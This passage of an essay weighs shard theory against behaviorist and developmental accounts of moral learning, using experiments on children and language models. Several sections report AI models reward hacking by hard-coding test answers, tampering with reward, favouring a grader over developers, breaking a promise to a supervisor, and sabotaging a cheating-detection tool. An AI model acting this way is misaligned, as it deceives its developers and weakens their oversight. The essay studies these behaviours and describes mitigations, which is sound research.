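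Skinner could answer that the shard is only a link between past rewards and present behavior, since those rewards built it. That is true in principle, but it helps him little in practice if each reward's effect depends on what all the earlier ones left behind. Turner and Pope also rely on a model of the world that forms without reward, as Tolman did to explain how his rats learned a maze by wandering around it. So Millidge's charge fits the early steps of the juice example well but fits the toddler's planning badly, unless one counts Tolman and Bandura as behaviorists of the same kind as Skinner.

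### Who controls the reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might work, argued that even if Turner and Pope are right that reward builds people's values, it doesn't follow that parents could build whatever child they liked by handing out the right rewards. Watson had claimed he could do this with any healthy infant.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes (2023) says that people's goals develop by reinforcement learning during their lives, and that parents, short of abuse and neglect, have little lasting effect on their children's personalities. People often think these beliefs conflict, an impression he attributes to the old feud between Skinner's followers and their opponents. He says Watson's conclusion follows from reinforcement only if parents control the child's reward and learning stops when the child grows up,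 and he rejects both assumptions.

The reward that matters is a signal inside the child's brain, and the child's genes largely determine what triggers it. Parents can only try to trigger it from outside. Byrnes imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts inherently rewarding and whose parents praise obedience. The inner reward comes at the exact moment of the defiant thought, is always rewarding, and might occur 3,000 times a day. His parents might praise him a few times a day, sometimes after defiance they didn't catch, and he might not enjoy the praise anyway. In time he will learn to do whatever feels best to him when his parents are around, which may be quite different from what they hoped to teach.

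Byrnes made up the figure of 3,000, and he admits that nobody knows what sort of inborn circuit would make defiance rewarding. But his argument depends only on the imbalance, and it explains some of what Sears and his successors found. A mother who slaps a boy for touching a truck punishes one act in a day full of thoughts she can't see. The argument counts less against Skinner, who never assumed that parents decide what reinforces a child.

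Byrnes also argues that people keep learning. A child may learn to be quiet at home because that works best with his parents, but later he learns what works with friends, at a job and in a marriage. Byrnes thinks that moving between these settings "shakes the jar", so that people eventually try most ways of living and settle on those that suit their own reward circuits. He cites the rapid change in American opinion on gay marriage as evidence that adults are not stuck with what they learned early. He allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

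Skinner would have agreed here too, since extinction is a form of learning that never stops. Byrnes has since made the same point that a mouse drops a learned response once nothing reinforces it, so behaviorism, taken seriously, doesn't predict that childhood training lasts. He is really arguing against Watson, who expected infants' conditioned fears to last a lifetime.

Byrnes's argument is hard to reconcile with shard theory. Turner and Pope think that the order of a person's experiences matters, because early shards influence which situations he later enters and so which rewards he gets. A boy who has come to care about his sister will avoid plans that would turn him into someone who doesn't. If people try as many ways of living as Byrnes supposes, such early differences should mostly disappear, and people with similar reward circuits should end up with similar values. One reader objected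 to Byrnes that there are too many ways to live for anyone to try them all in a lifetime. How far the two views differ depends on how much of adult character is heritable.

### Does the learner come to want reward?

The longest argument has been over the claim that a learner wants juice rather than reward. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, for example, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He thought reinforcement would seldom produce such an agent. But in a footnote to the same essay, he conceded that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. This concession is awkward for his view, even though he adds that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably not the same.

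In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern argued that the claim fails even there, because a model-free method can train a network that plans. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left, and if the levers are swapped after training stops, it keeps choosing left forever. But if the same method trains a network that has a record of its past rewards, on levers that are swapped from time to time, that network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then abruptly switches, without further training.

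Some arithmetic shows why five failures might be enough. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and that the network starts by putting the odds of a swap at 1 to 999. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4. After four failures the odds are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999, just better than even. A network that behaves this way uses reward as evidence about the world and acts to get more of it.

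Gwern's example refutes the idea that a simple training method can produce only habits. It is less clear whether the network wants reward in Turner's sense, because in this task choosing the right lever and getting the reward are the same thing. To find out, someone would have to offer the network the reward without the lever.

Seth Herd, who spent years researching dopamine and decision-making, argued in the same discussion that people pursue reward, but badly. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" would give a person a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences, yet most people say they would refuse to get in. Turner would explain the refusal by shards that formed around real friends and real dogs. Herd thinks people estimate future reward by imagining a few vivid scenes, and the thought of a grieving family outweighs everything else. He expects more rational people to pursue reward more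 consistently. That prediction could distinguish the two views, since shard theory gives no reason to expect clearer thinking to make the machine more attractive.

Turner returned to the question in an essay published on TurnTrout in late 2025. By then language models had become notorious for "reward hacking", such as writing in the expected answers to a test instead of writing a working program. Turner argued that a model can exploit this kind of loophole in a task without caring about the reward signal. When the AI company Anthropic gave a model chances to tamper with its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

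But he withdrew one of his 2022 arguments, that a learner can't come to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know that reward exists. This still seems right for people, who love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. It is wrong for language models, which have read a great deal about reward before reinforcement begins, so training can strengthen an idea they already have. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

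The strongest evidence against the spirit of his 2022 essay came in July 2026 from researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of several successive versions of a model, saved during a reinforcement-training run of OpenAI's o3 before any safety training. They then trained the copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, favored one style of code while OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The copies should follow the leadership's preference if the model acts only on what its developers want, and the grader's if it seeks a high score.

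The later versions followed the grader more than the early ones did, even against users and developers, while their responses to the other authorities changed comparatively little. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. In later versions, whether the model kept that promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The measure also gave the expected result for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding test, that model showed a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original.

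These results don't meet Turner's conditions, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, whatever its reason, and none of their tests required it to tamper with the signal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that cares about the reward for its current action from one that wants developers to choose it for use and would give up reward for that. It excludes a model that writes in test answers by rote, the case Millidge's footnote fits best. Even so, the trend is in the direction Turner thought unlikely in 2022, and reinforcement learning seems to be driving it.

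Turner still defends his essay's central claim that reward is not by definition a learner's goal, and he still describes people and AI systems as bundles of shards, but he has done little to develop the theory. When a critic complained that its supporters had never explained how a rational agent could emerge from competing shards, Turner answered that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Pope's fullest account of how values form is still his 2023 interview.

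Turner's concession about language models may apply to children more than he allows. A four-year-old knows nothing about dopamine, but he has known for years that his mother praises some things and punishes others. When he leaves the truck alone, credit assignment could be strengthening the thought "my sister would be sad" or the thought "Mom might check". Højmark and his colleagues could distinguish these two kinds of motive in a model by changing what it believed about its grader. Experimenters have long done something similar with children by leaving the room.

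## Which objections shard theory answers and which it inherits

Turner and Pope wrote about juice, friends and drowning strangers, and didn't set out to answer Bandura or Kohlberg. Some of what they wrote bears directly on the objections that weakened conditioning accounts of conscience. For other objections, a sympathetic reader has to work out a reply from the theory's assumptions. The theory deserves less credit for those replies, because the reader already knows what results they have to fit.

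| Objection to conditioning accounts | Shard theory's best reply | Whose reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct varies with the situation | Different situations trigger different shards | Turner and Pope's | Answered |
| Reasons change what punishment teaches | Reward and punishment act on whatever the learner is thinking | Turner's, though applying it to children is a reconstruction | Largely answered |
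| Children learn without reinforcement | Prediction builds knowledge without reward | Turner and Pope's for knowledge, a reconstruction for imitation | Answered for knowledge but not for motives |
| Judgment develops in order | A child can't value what he can't yet think about | Reconstruction | Mostly stands |
| Prizes can weaken helping | A prize strengthens thoughts about prizes | Reconstruction | Mostly stands |
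| Much is inborn | Genes build the reward circuits | Turner and Pope's | Partly answered |
| A theorist can invent past reinforcement to fit any conduct | Test the theory's assumptions, or record the learner's history | Turner's for the assumptions, a reconstruction for the history | Stands for people, less so for machines |

### Honest in one setting

Hartshorne and May's pupils often cheated on one kind of test and not on another, which is hard to explain if honesty is a single trait. Turner and Pope would expect this, because they define a shard partly by the situations that trigger it. A boy might have one shard formed around his teacher's approval in arithmetic and another formed around winning at games. The small general component of honesty that Burton found could come from shards that nearly every situation triggers, such as one formed around parents' approval.

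A behaviorist who believes in separate habits predicts the same low correlations, so the pupils' behavior doesn't favor shard theory over Watson's account. To tell the two theories apart, researchers need a learner whose whole training they know, and language models come close to that.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then answered questions that had nothing to do with cooking. It gave a malicious or dangerous answer 8.7 percent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

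In another experiment, they mixed ordinary helpful conversations with computer code that contained hidden security flaws. With 20 percent flawed code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, so it would have passed a test that used only those questions. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when it had to put its answer in a template that looked like code.

The fish result is hard to explain as a list of habits. Nobody had trained the model to give bad advice about boredom, so it had learned something broader than poisoning recipes. Yet this tendency appeared only when prompts involved the sea. A general disposition tied to a narrow cue is much closer to a shard than to Watson's conditioned reflexes. The model learned by copying examples, though, so the experiment doesn't show that reward produces such dispositions.

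### What the learner was thinking

Parke found that a late punishment restrained boys nearly as well as an early one if an adult had explained the rule. Aronfreed replied that fear can attach to the thought of an act. Turner's account of the hot stove is similar but covers reward as well as punishment. Turner didn't discuss Parke's boys, but his account extends easily to them. An adult who says that the toy might break gives the boy a different thought to have when he hears the noise used as punishment.

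If the reply is right, two learners who do the same thing and get the same reward, but have different reasons in mind, should behave differently afterward. Nobody can check a boy's thoughts at the moment of punishment, but researchers can test the prediction in language models, because they can choose exactly which instructions and written reasoning accompany a model's answers in training.

Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, with Turner as their mentor, did this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, because the only way to pass it was to write in the wrong answer for that case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write in the wrong answer, and it did so 28 percent of the time. They threw those answers away, checked the rest, and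 kept 146 honest solutions.

They then trained the model on the honest solutions, with and without the instruction to pass the tests by any means. When they kept the instruction, the model cheated less afterward. When they deleted it, the model cheated more than before training, even though every solution it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this result. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent included a plan to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. One passage described a possible workaround for the faulty tests, but the model then wrote the correct program. Training on this reasoning with the instruction deleted taught the model to reason about passing tests even when nobody had mentioned them. Turner counted this as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to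 it.

The honest answers still had an effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot before training, cheated less after training on the same solutions without the instruction, though more than when the instruction was kept. So training on honest conduct can make a dishonest model more honest or a fairly honest model less honest, depending on whether the honest answer or the dishonest thought is more novel to the model.

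A commenter noticed that the result supports a narrower claim than Turner's. Training made a certain kind of written reasoning more likely, and the model then acted on what it wrote. That doesn't show that training strengthened the hidden computation that originally produced each answer, since there may be an easier way to make the same words more likely. Training a model on the programs without the reasoning would help separate these two effects, and Azarbal agreed that this would be worth doing.

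In December 2025 Azarbal, Turner and colleagues used the effect in a method they call recontextualization. They collect answers that a model gives when told to behave well, then train it on those answers as if the instructions had allowed it to misbehave. The model learns to behave well even when it is allowed to misbehave. In their experiments, this reduced both cheating on faulty tests and flattery of users.

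### Permission to misbehave

Two other teams had shown in October 2025 that an instruction could also keep a model from learning bad behavior. They called the method inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and all capitals. The model would ordinarily pick up both habits, but after training with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, it answered in English, often still in capitals.

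Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, did the same with cheating. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, only on programs that passed the visible test by including its expected answer in the code. If the training instructions had asked for such programs, the model cheated less when later instructions did not. With two of the four wordings tested, it wrote more correct programs than it had before training, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write proper code.

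The training answers in each comparison were identical, so the instruction must account for the difference. Its content also mattered, since unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, helped much less. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that drew out the bad behavior more strongly before training usually protected the model better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this.

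Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to change. This is close to Rescorla and Wagner's rule that learning depends on surprise. It also resembles the attribution account of why children who were promised a prize for drawing later drew less.

Both teams had their models copy examples, whereas Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning in a study published in November 2025. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests in environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of trials. When the instructions said cheating was acceptable,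 the model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

A theory that considers only acts and their consequences would have trouble explaining this difference, because both models were rewarded for cheating. Skinner could call the instruction a discriminative stimulus, which signals when an act will be rewarded. That explains how cheating could come to depend on the instruction. It explains the sabotage less well, because nobody had rewarded sabotage, with or without permission. The model that cheated against the rules seems to have learned something different about itself or its situation.

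The protection is incomplete. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models that cheated nearly every time during training almost stopped when the instruction was removed. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method protected models only partly during reinforcement learning in later work. It also mentions a study by Riché and Warncke that attributes some of the benefit to training with any fixed instruction and then removing it. Tan and colleagues had tested this with a dummy instruction that closely resembled the real one, and it didn't work. The instruction's content therefore matters, though perhaps less than the first results implied.

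The instructions also worked partly through their wording rather than their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the original one. Many also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with the opposite meaning but most of the same words.

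The theory of learned fear had the same trouble with sentences that sound alike but differ in meaning. These language models had been trained on far more text than any child reads, but training still tied some of their behavior to the form of a sentence rather than its meaning. Writing out reasoning helped, and so did training a model on its own answers, but neither removed the problem. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions and then tested on unrelated questions under the original instruction. It gave bad answers to 11.6 percent of them after training on its own false answers, and 21.6 percent after training on another model's.

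These experiments show that some learning systems can learn different things from the same rewarded act, depending on the reasons that accompanied it. This makes Aronfreed's revision of Mowrer more credible than it was in 1968, when nobody could vary the thought and hold everything else fixed. The experiments can't show that children learn this way, because a language model has been trained on many stories about permission and cheating before the experiment begins, feels no pain, and learns by a procedure that adjusts all its connections at once.

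A similar experiment with children would be easy to run. An adult could give two groups the same stickers for telling the same harmless fibs, after explaining to only one group that the game is about pretending. If shard theory is right, the group that didn't get the explanation should fib more in a different game the next day.

### Knowledge without reward

Children in Bandura's experiments could reproduce an adult's attack on a doll even if they had only seen him punished for it. Shard theory explains this better than Skinner did, because Turner and Pope assume that the brain learns mostly by prediction. A child who watches the adult pick up a mallet predicts what will happen next, and if the prediction is wrong, the child learns from the error without any reward. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and language models learn most of what they know this way, by predicting the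 next word.

Turner and Pope don't apply the idea to the Bobo doll experiment, but it extends easily. After watching the adult, the child has a model of the world that includes the mallet, the kick and the spanking the adult received. This model predicts that copying the adult will lead to a spanking, so the child's shards weigh against it. When the experimenter offers stickers, the model predicts stickers instead, and the child copies the adult. Bandura's distinction between learning an act and performing it becomes a distinction between the model of the world and the shards that use it.

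This explains how a child knows what to do, but not why he so often wants to copy people when he has nothing to gain. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps, such as poking a stick into an empty compartment. When the box was transparent, so that the steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children kept copying them.

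In shard theory, wants come from reinforcement, so children who want to copy others must have found copying rewarding. Adults may have praised them for it, as operant theorists said of generalized imitation. Or children may be born with a reward circuit that responds when they match someone else, which would be a substantial addition to a theory meant to rely on simple circuits.

Some psychologists think imitation shapes values directly. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, gives it a separate role from conditioned reinforcement. When a society changes, reinforcement pulls people's values toward whatever is now rewarded, while imitation keeps them close to the values of the people around them, which makes the change less abrupt. Suppose a family moves from a village where neighbors share tools to a city where nobody does. On Rigoli's account, the children should keep lending things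 for longer than they would if only rewards shaped their values, because they are still copying their parents.

In language models, learning facts is also hard to separate from acquiring values. A model that has only learned to predict text can already write as a helpful assistant or a malicious one. Inoculation prompting depends on this, since an instruction can't elicit a character the model hasn't learned. If a model can learn these characters from prediction alone, reward may select among values more than it creates them.

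### The missing middle

Kohlberg's boys moved through his lower stages in a fixed order that nobody seemed to have taught them. Shard theory can explain part of this if a shard can form only around a concept the child already has. A four-year-old understands spankings but has no idea what would happen to a society in which everyone stole, so he could develop a shard around avoiding punishment long before he could develop one around keeping order.

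This reconstruction explains why some reasons can't come early, but not why people stop relying on the earlier ones. Adults still understand spankings. Rest found that young people preferred arguments above their own stage, and Walker found that hearing arguments from the stage below didn't move children back to it. If shards only accumulate and compete, a vivid threat of punishment should often outweigh a subtle argument about society. One could add that the new shards earn more reward in adult life, but nobody has measured whether they do.

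Shard theory's emphasis on personal history makes the order of the stages harder to explain. If early shards influence later experiences, people with different childhoods should develop along different paths. Yet Snarey found the lower stages in the same order almost everywhere. A defender could answer that children everywhere start out small and dependent on adults, then spend more time with other children, and later join a wider society. That is plausible, and close to what Piaget said. But the order would then come from what childhoods have in common, and shard theory would add nothing to the explanation.

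Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, complained that nobody had explained how a rational agent emerges from shards. He thought the theory's supporters had neglected this question because they were so determined to refute the picture of a mind as a perfectly rational maximizer. Another reader asked more mildly how simple rules such as "if there is juice nearby, go to it" develop into shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another. Turner agreed that the explanation had a substantial gap.

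Ngo's own proposal is a hierarchy in which simple rules combine into larger units, with higher units pursuing goals more consistently. Ordinary concerns for particular people, for example, might combine into a general principle of doing the most good. In a child, "don't hit Anna", "don't take Ben's truck" and "wait your turn" might become "treat people fairly", which the child would then apply to cases that none of the three rules covered.

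Kohlberg spent his career on this part of development. His account of what moved boys from one stage to the next was also vague, but he did describe the stages. Until somebody specifies how shards combine, shard theory doesn't predict any particular sequence, and Kohlberg's objection to reinforcement stands.

### The cubes again

Toddlers who had received cubes for helping later helped much less than those who had received nothing. Turner and Pope didn't discuss such results, but their account of credit assignment suggests an explanation. When a child hands a pen back to a woman because she can't reach it, that thought is strengthened. If he is thinking about the cube instead, the reward strengthens that thought, which won't prompt him to help once the cubes run out.

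Reward prediction makes it hard to explain why toddlers help less after they stop being rewarded for it. Suppose helping is worth 4 to a toddler for its own sake and receiving a cube as a reward adds 6. With a learning rate of 0.3, five cubes raise the value he expects from 4 to about 9 (10 − 6 × 0.7⁵). When the cubes stop, his expectation falls to 7.5, then to about 6.4, and continues toward 4 without dropping below it. He should therefore always be at least as willing to help as a child who never received a cube, but Warneken and Tomasello found that the rewarded children were less willing.

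A defender has to add an assumption, perhaps that the toddler is disappointed when no cube comes, and that the disappointment mildly punishes everything he was thinking, including the thought that the woman needed her pen. This would push the value below 4. The children who lost their praise hardly changed, though, so the defender must also assume that toddlers mind losing a cube much more than losing a thank-you. That may be true, but the theory didn't predict it.

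A comparison with inoculation prompting explains why rewarded helping doesn't last. A model that cheats under instruction largely stops when the instruction is removed, and a child who helps in exchange for cubes helps less when the cubes stop. The comparison doesn't explain why the rewarded toddlers then helped less than children who had never been rewarded, since the models mostly returned to about where they had started.

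The surprise certificate is also hard for the theory to explain. An unexpected reward produces the largest prediction error, so it should strengthen drawing more than an expected one does. Yet the children in Lepper's study who got a surprise certificate later drew hardly more than those who got nothing. One certificate may be too little reinforcement to increase drawing, but then one promised certificate should also have been too little to reduce it.

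A further experiment could bring in a second adult who has never handed out cubes. Shard theory ties dispositions to the situations that formed them, so the rewarded toddlers should help the newcomer about as readily as unrewarded toddlers do. If they have instead come to see helping in general as something done for a reward, they should help her less too.

### What genes can specify

The Brelands' raccoon washed its coins and Garcia's rats associated their sickness with the taste of the water, so behaviorists could no longer treat an animal as a blank slate. In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, accused shard theory of bringing the blank slate back. He disputed Turner and Pope's assumption that the cortex is nearly blank, arguing that almost every measured human trait is partly heritable, including political, religious and moral values.

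Heritability is the share of the differences among people that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins correlate at 0.64 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.34, doubling the gap gives a heritability of about 60 percent (2 × 0.30). The home that the twins share accounts for the remaining 0.04 of the identical twins' correlation (0.64 − 0.60).

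These figures are close to those Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found in 2006 in a British study of more than 9,000 pairs of twins, whose parents rated how kind and helpful they were. At age seven, genes accounted for 61 percent of the differences between children and the shared home for 3 percent. At age two, the figures were 32 and 47 percent. Parents' ratings are a crude measure, and parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are. But Miller cited a review of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 49 percent and the shared home usually mattered little.

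Miller thought the rise in heritability with age was especially bad for shard theory. He argued that if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience does the rest, the genes' influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

Pope replied that he had never meant to defend a blank slate. He guessed that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. He wrote that shard theory concerns *how* genes influence values and is compatible with a wide range of heritabilities, though probably not with extreme genetic determinism.

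Byrnes explained the rise with age. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose inborn reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who grows up without hearing any and so has no such views as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has probably come across the ideas that suit her. Two people with similar circuits will find similar ways of living once they have had time to come across them.

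I think shard theory answers the objection from heritability, since genes can influence values by influencing what a person finds rewarding. But if moral differences between children come largely from their reward circuits, then most of the explanation lies in those circuits, which shard theory doesn't describe. To explain Garcia's rats, genes must also shape how an animal assigns credit for an outcome, because that is where the rats were biased.

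An adoption study gives a better idea of how genes and reinforcement can work together. In 2016 Luke Hyde, Rebecca Waller and colleagues reported on 561 families who had adopted children at or near birth. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of serious antisocial behavior showed less guilt and concern for others at about age two, even though those mothers hadn't raised them. This inherited risk had much less effect when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged her child. The researchers didn't assign mothers to give praise, and an easygoing toddler may attract more of it. But an adoptive mother and her child don't share genes that could explain both her behavior and his temperament, as a biological mother and child might.

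### Can genes find a thought?

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022), Turner argued for keeping the inborn part simple. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees can't write code in advance that measures how many trees the AI is thinking about, because nobody knows where the trained network will represent the idea of a tree. The same problem applies to genes and the idea of death, or of cheating on a partner, so genes can't attach fear or guilt directly to the thought of either.

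Genes can attach reactions to the senses, because the nerves from the eye and tongue reach the brain in predictable places. Turner accepts that a circuit could exist that detects cute faces and triggers reward, but he doubts that evolution could have found a fixed location for the idea of a person. The brains of people born blind organize themselves differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location would miss the idea, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

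Turner first put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 percent. He raised it to about 8 percent after talking to Ngo, then lowered it to 3 percent after reading about a 1950s dispute. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman pointed to evidence that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behavior innate stops people from asking how it develops.

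Those odds seem overconfident. Readers suggested several ways genes might locate a concept without specifying in advance where the brain will store it. A newly hatched bird has a crude inborn preference for certain shapes and movements, which draws its attention to its mother so that it learns what she looks like. What it has learned then takes over from the inborn preference. Other readers pointed out that animals regulated hunger, mating and responses to danger long before they had a cortex, so evolution could connect new ideas to those older bodily signals. Genes might also locate a concept by what activates it.

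Byrnes, who agrees with much of Turner's argument, described how inborn reactions and learning might combine in a reply to LawrenceC's summary of shard theory. He divided disgust into an inborn reaction, a learned concept of disgust, and a learned tendency to react to particular things. In his account, that tendency feeds into an old part of the brain that also receives tastes and smells directly. A child could then be born with a reaction to rotten food and learn to feel something like it about a cruel joke. Byrnes was less sure about deference to authority. A child can learn from ordinary experience that a bigger girl will beat him up, but Byrnes suspected that some inborn reactions also help people form hierarchies.

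### Babies and helpers

If infants preferred kindness before they had much chance to learn it, that would be a more direct challenge. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 26 of 28 chose the helper. Few parents are likely to have praised babies that young for preferring helpers.

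Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a conditioning explanation in 2012. The climber had bounced up and down after reaching the top, and babies like bouncing. When the researchers made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the shape that had pushed it down. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in the new version didn't point toward the top, so the babies might not have known what it wanted. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian still found that about two-thirds of infants and toddlers chose the helpful character.

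Then 37 laboratories ran the experiment together, in a project called ManyBabies that Hamlin helped to lead. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the results in 2024. They analyzed 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 300 saw the climber, and the rest saw an object without a face. Only 49 percent of the infants who saw the climber chose the helper, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with two out of three babies preferring the helper.

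The babies watched a video instead of a live display, which may have held their attention less well, and a preference for helpers could still appear in other versions of the task. But the best-known evidence that infants are born judging kindness is now much weaker than it was when Turner and Pope wrote. This helps shard theory a little, and Skinner's account just as much, because neither has to explain why six-month-olds would prefer helpers anymore.

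### Sunflowers and invented histories

Chomsky complained that a follower of Skinner could always find some past reinforcement to explain whatever a person did. Turner and Pope anticipated this complaint by imagining a claim that people grow timid around sunflowers and asking which rewards could have built a shard for that. They couldn't think of any, so they concluded that there is no such shard and that their theory can't explain just any behavior.

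One reader suggested a missing history: sunflowers resemble other calm and beautiful things, such as the countryside, where a person might have learned to be quiet. He thought the theory had a problem either way, because if it can explain timidity around sunflowers, it can explain anything, and if it can't, it underestimates how freely people's minds make connections.

The sunflower example is a weak test, because Turner and Pope already knew that people aren't timid around sunflowers. If they had met a boy who was, they would presumably have looked for an explanation in his past, as Skinner would have. In a real test, researchers would use the theory to predict, before looking, which of two plausible things will happen.

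Another reader asked Turner for predictions that could prove the theory false. Turner answered that the best way to refute it was to disprove its assumptions. Shard theory would be mostly wrong, he said, if the brain turned out not to use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had equipped it with many specialized modules. He admitted that the theory doesn't exclude many values or actions, since the right history could produce almost any arrangement of shards, but added that people's values do vary a great deal.

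This describes the theory fairly but does little to defend it. Many researchers who reject shard theory also believe the brain uses reinforcement learning, so confirming that assumption doesn't favor Turner over them. A conditioning theorist in 1950 could have said just as truthfully that people differ because their histories differ.

The objection has less force for machines, because their training histories are recorded. Azarbal and Gillioz knew what their model had learned from because they had the 146 solutions, and they could change one instruction and train the model again. Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect answers might still teach the wrong lesson, though he said the prediction was not precise. Critics replied that anyone familiar with this kind of training would have given the result a reasonable chance, and that people had worried about models that do well for the wrong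 reasons long before 2022. Even so, Turner predicted an effect nobody had yet measured in that setting, which is more than the sunflower example offers.

A harder test would use two groups of forecasters. One would get a list of every answer a model produced in training and the reward for each. The other would also get the instructions and the model's written reasoning. Both would predict how the model will behave in new situations. If shard theory is right, the second group should do much better, and its advantage should be greatest where the model had given the same answer for different reasons.

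No one can give forecasters such a record of a child. Researchers have strapped cameras to babies' heads and collected dozens of hours of what one child saw and heard, but the recordings can't show which moments triggered reward signals in his brain or what he was thinking at the time.
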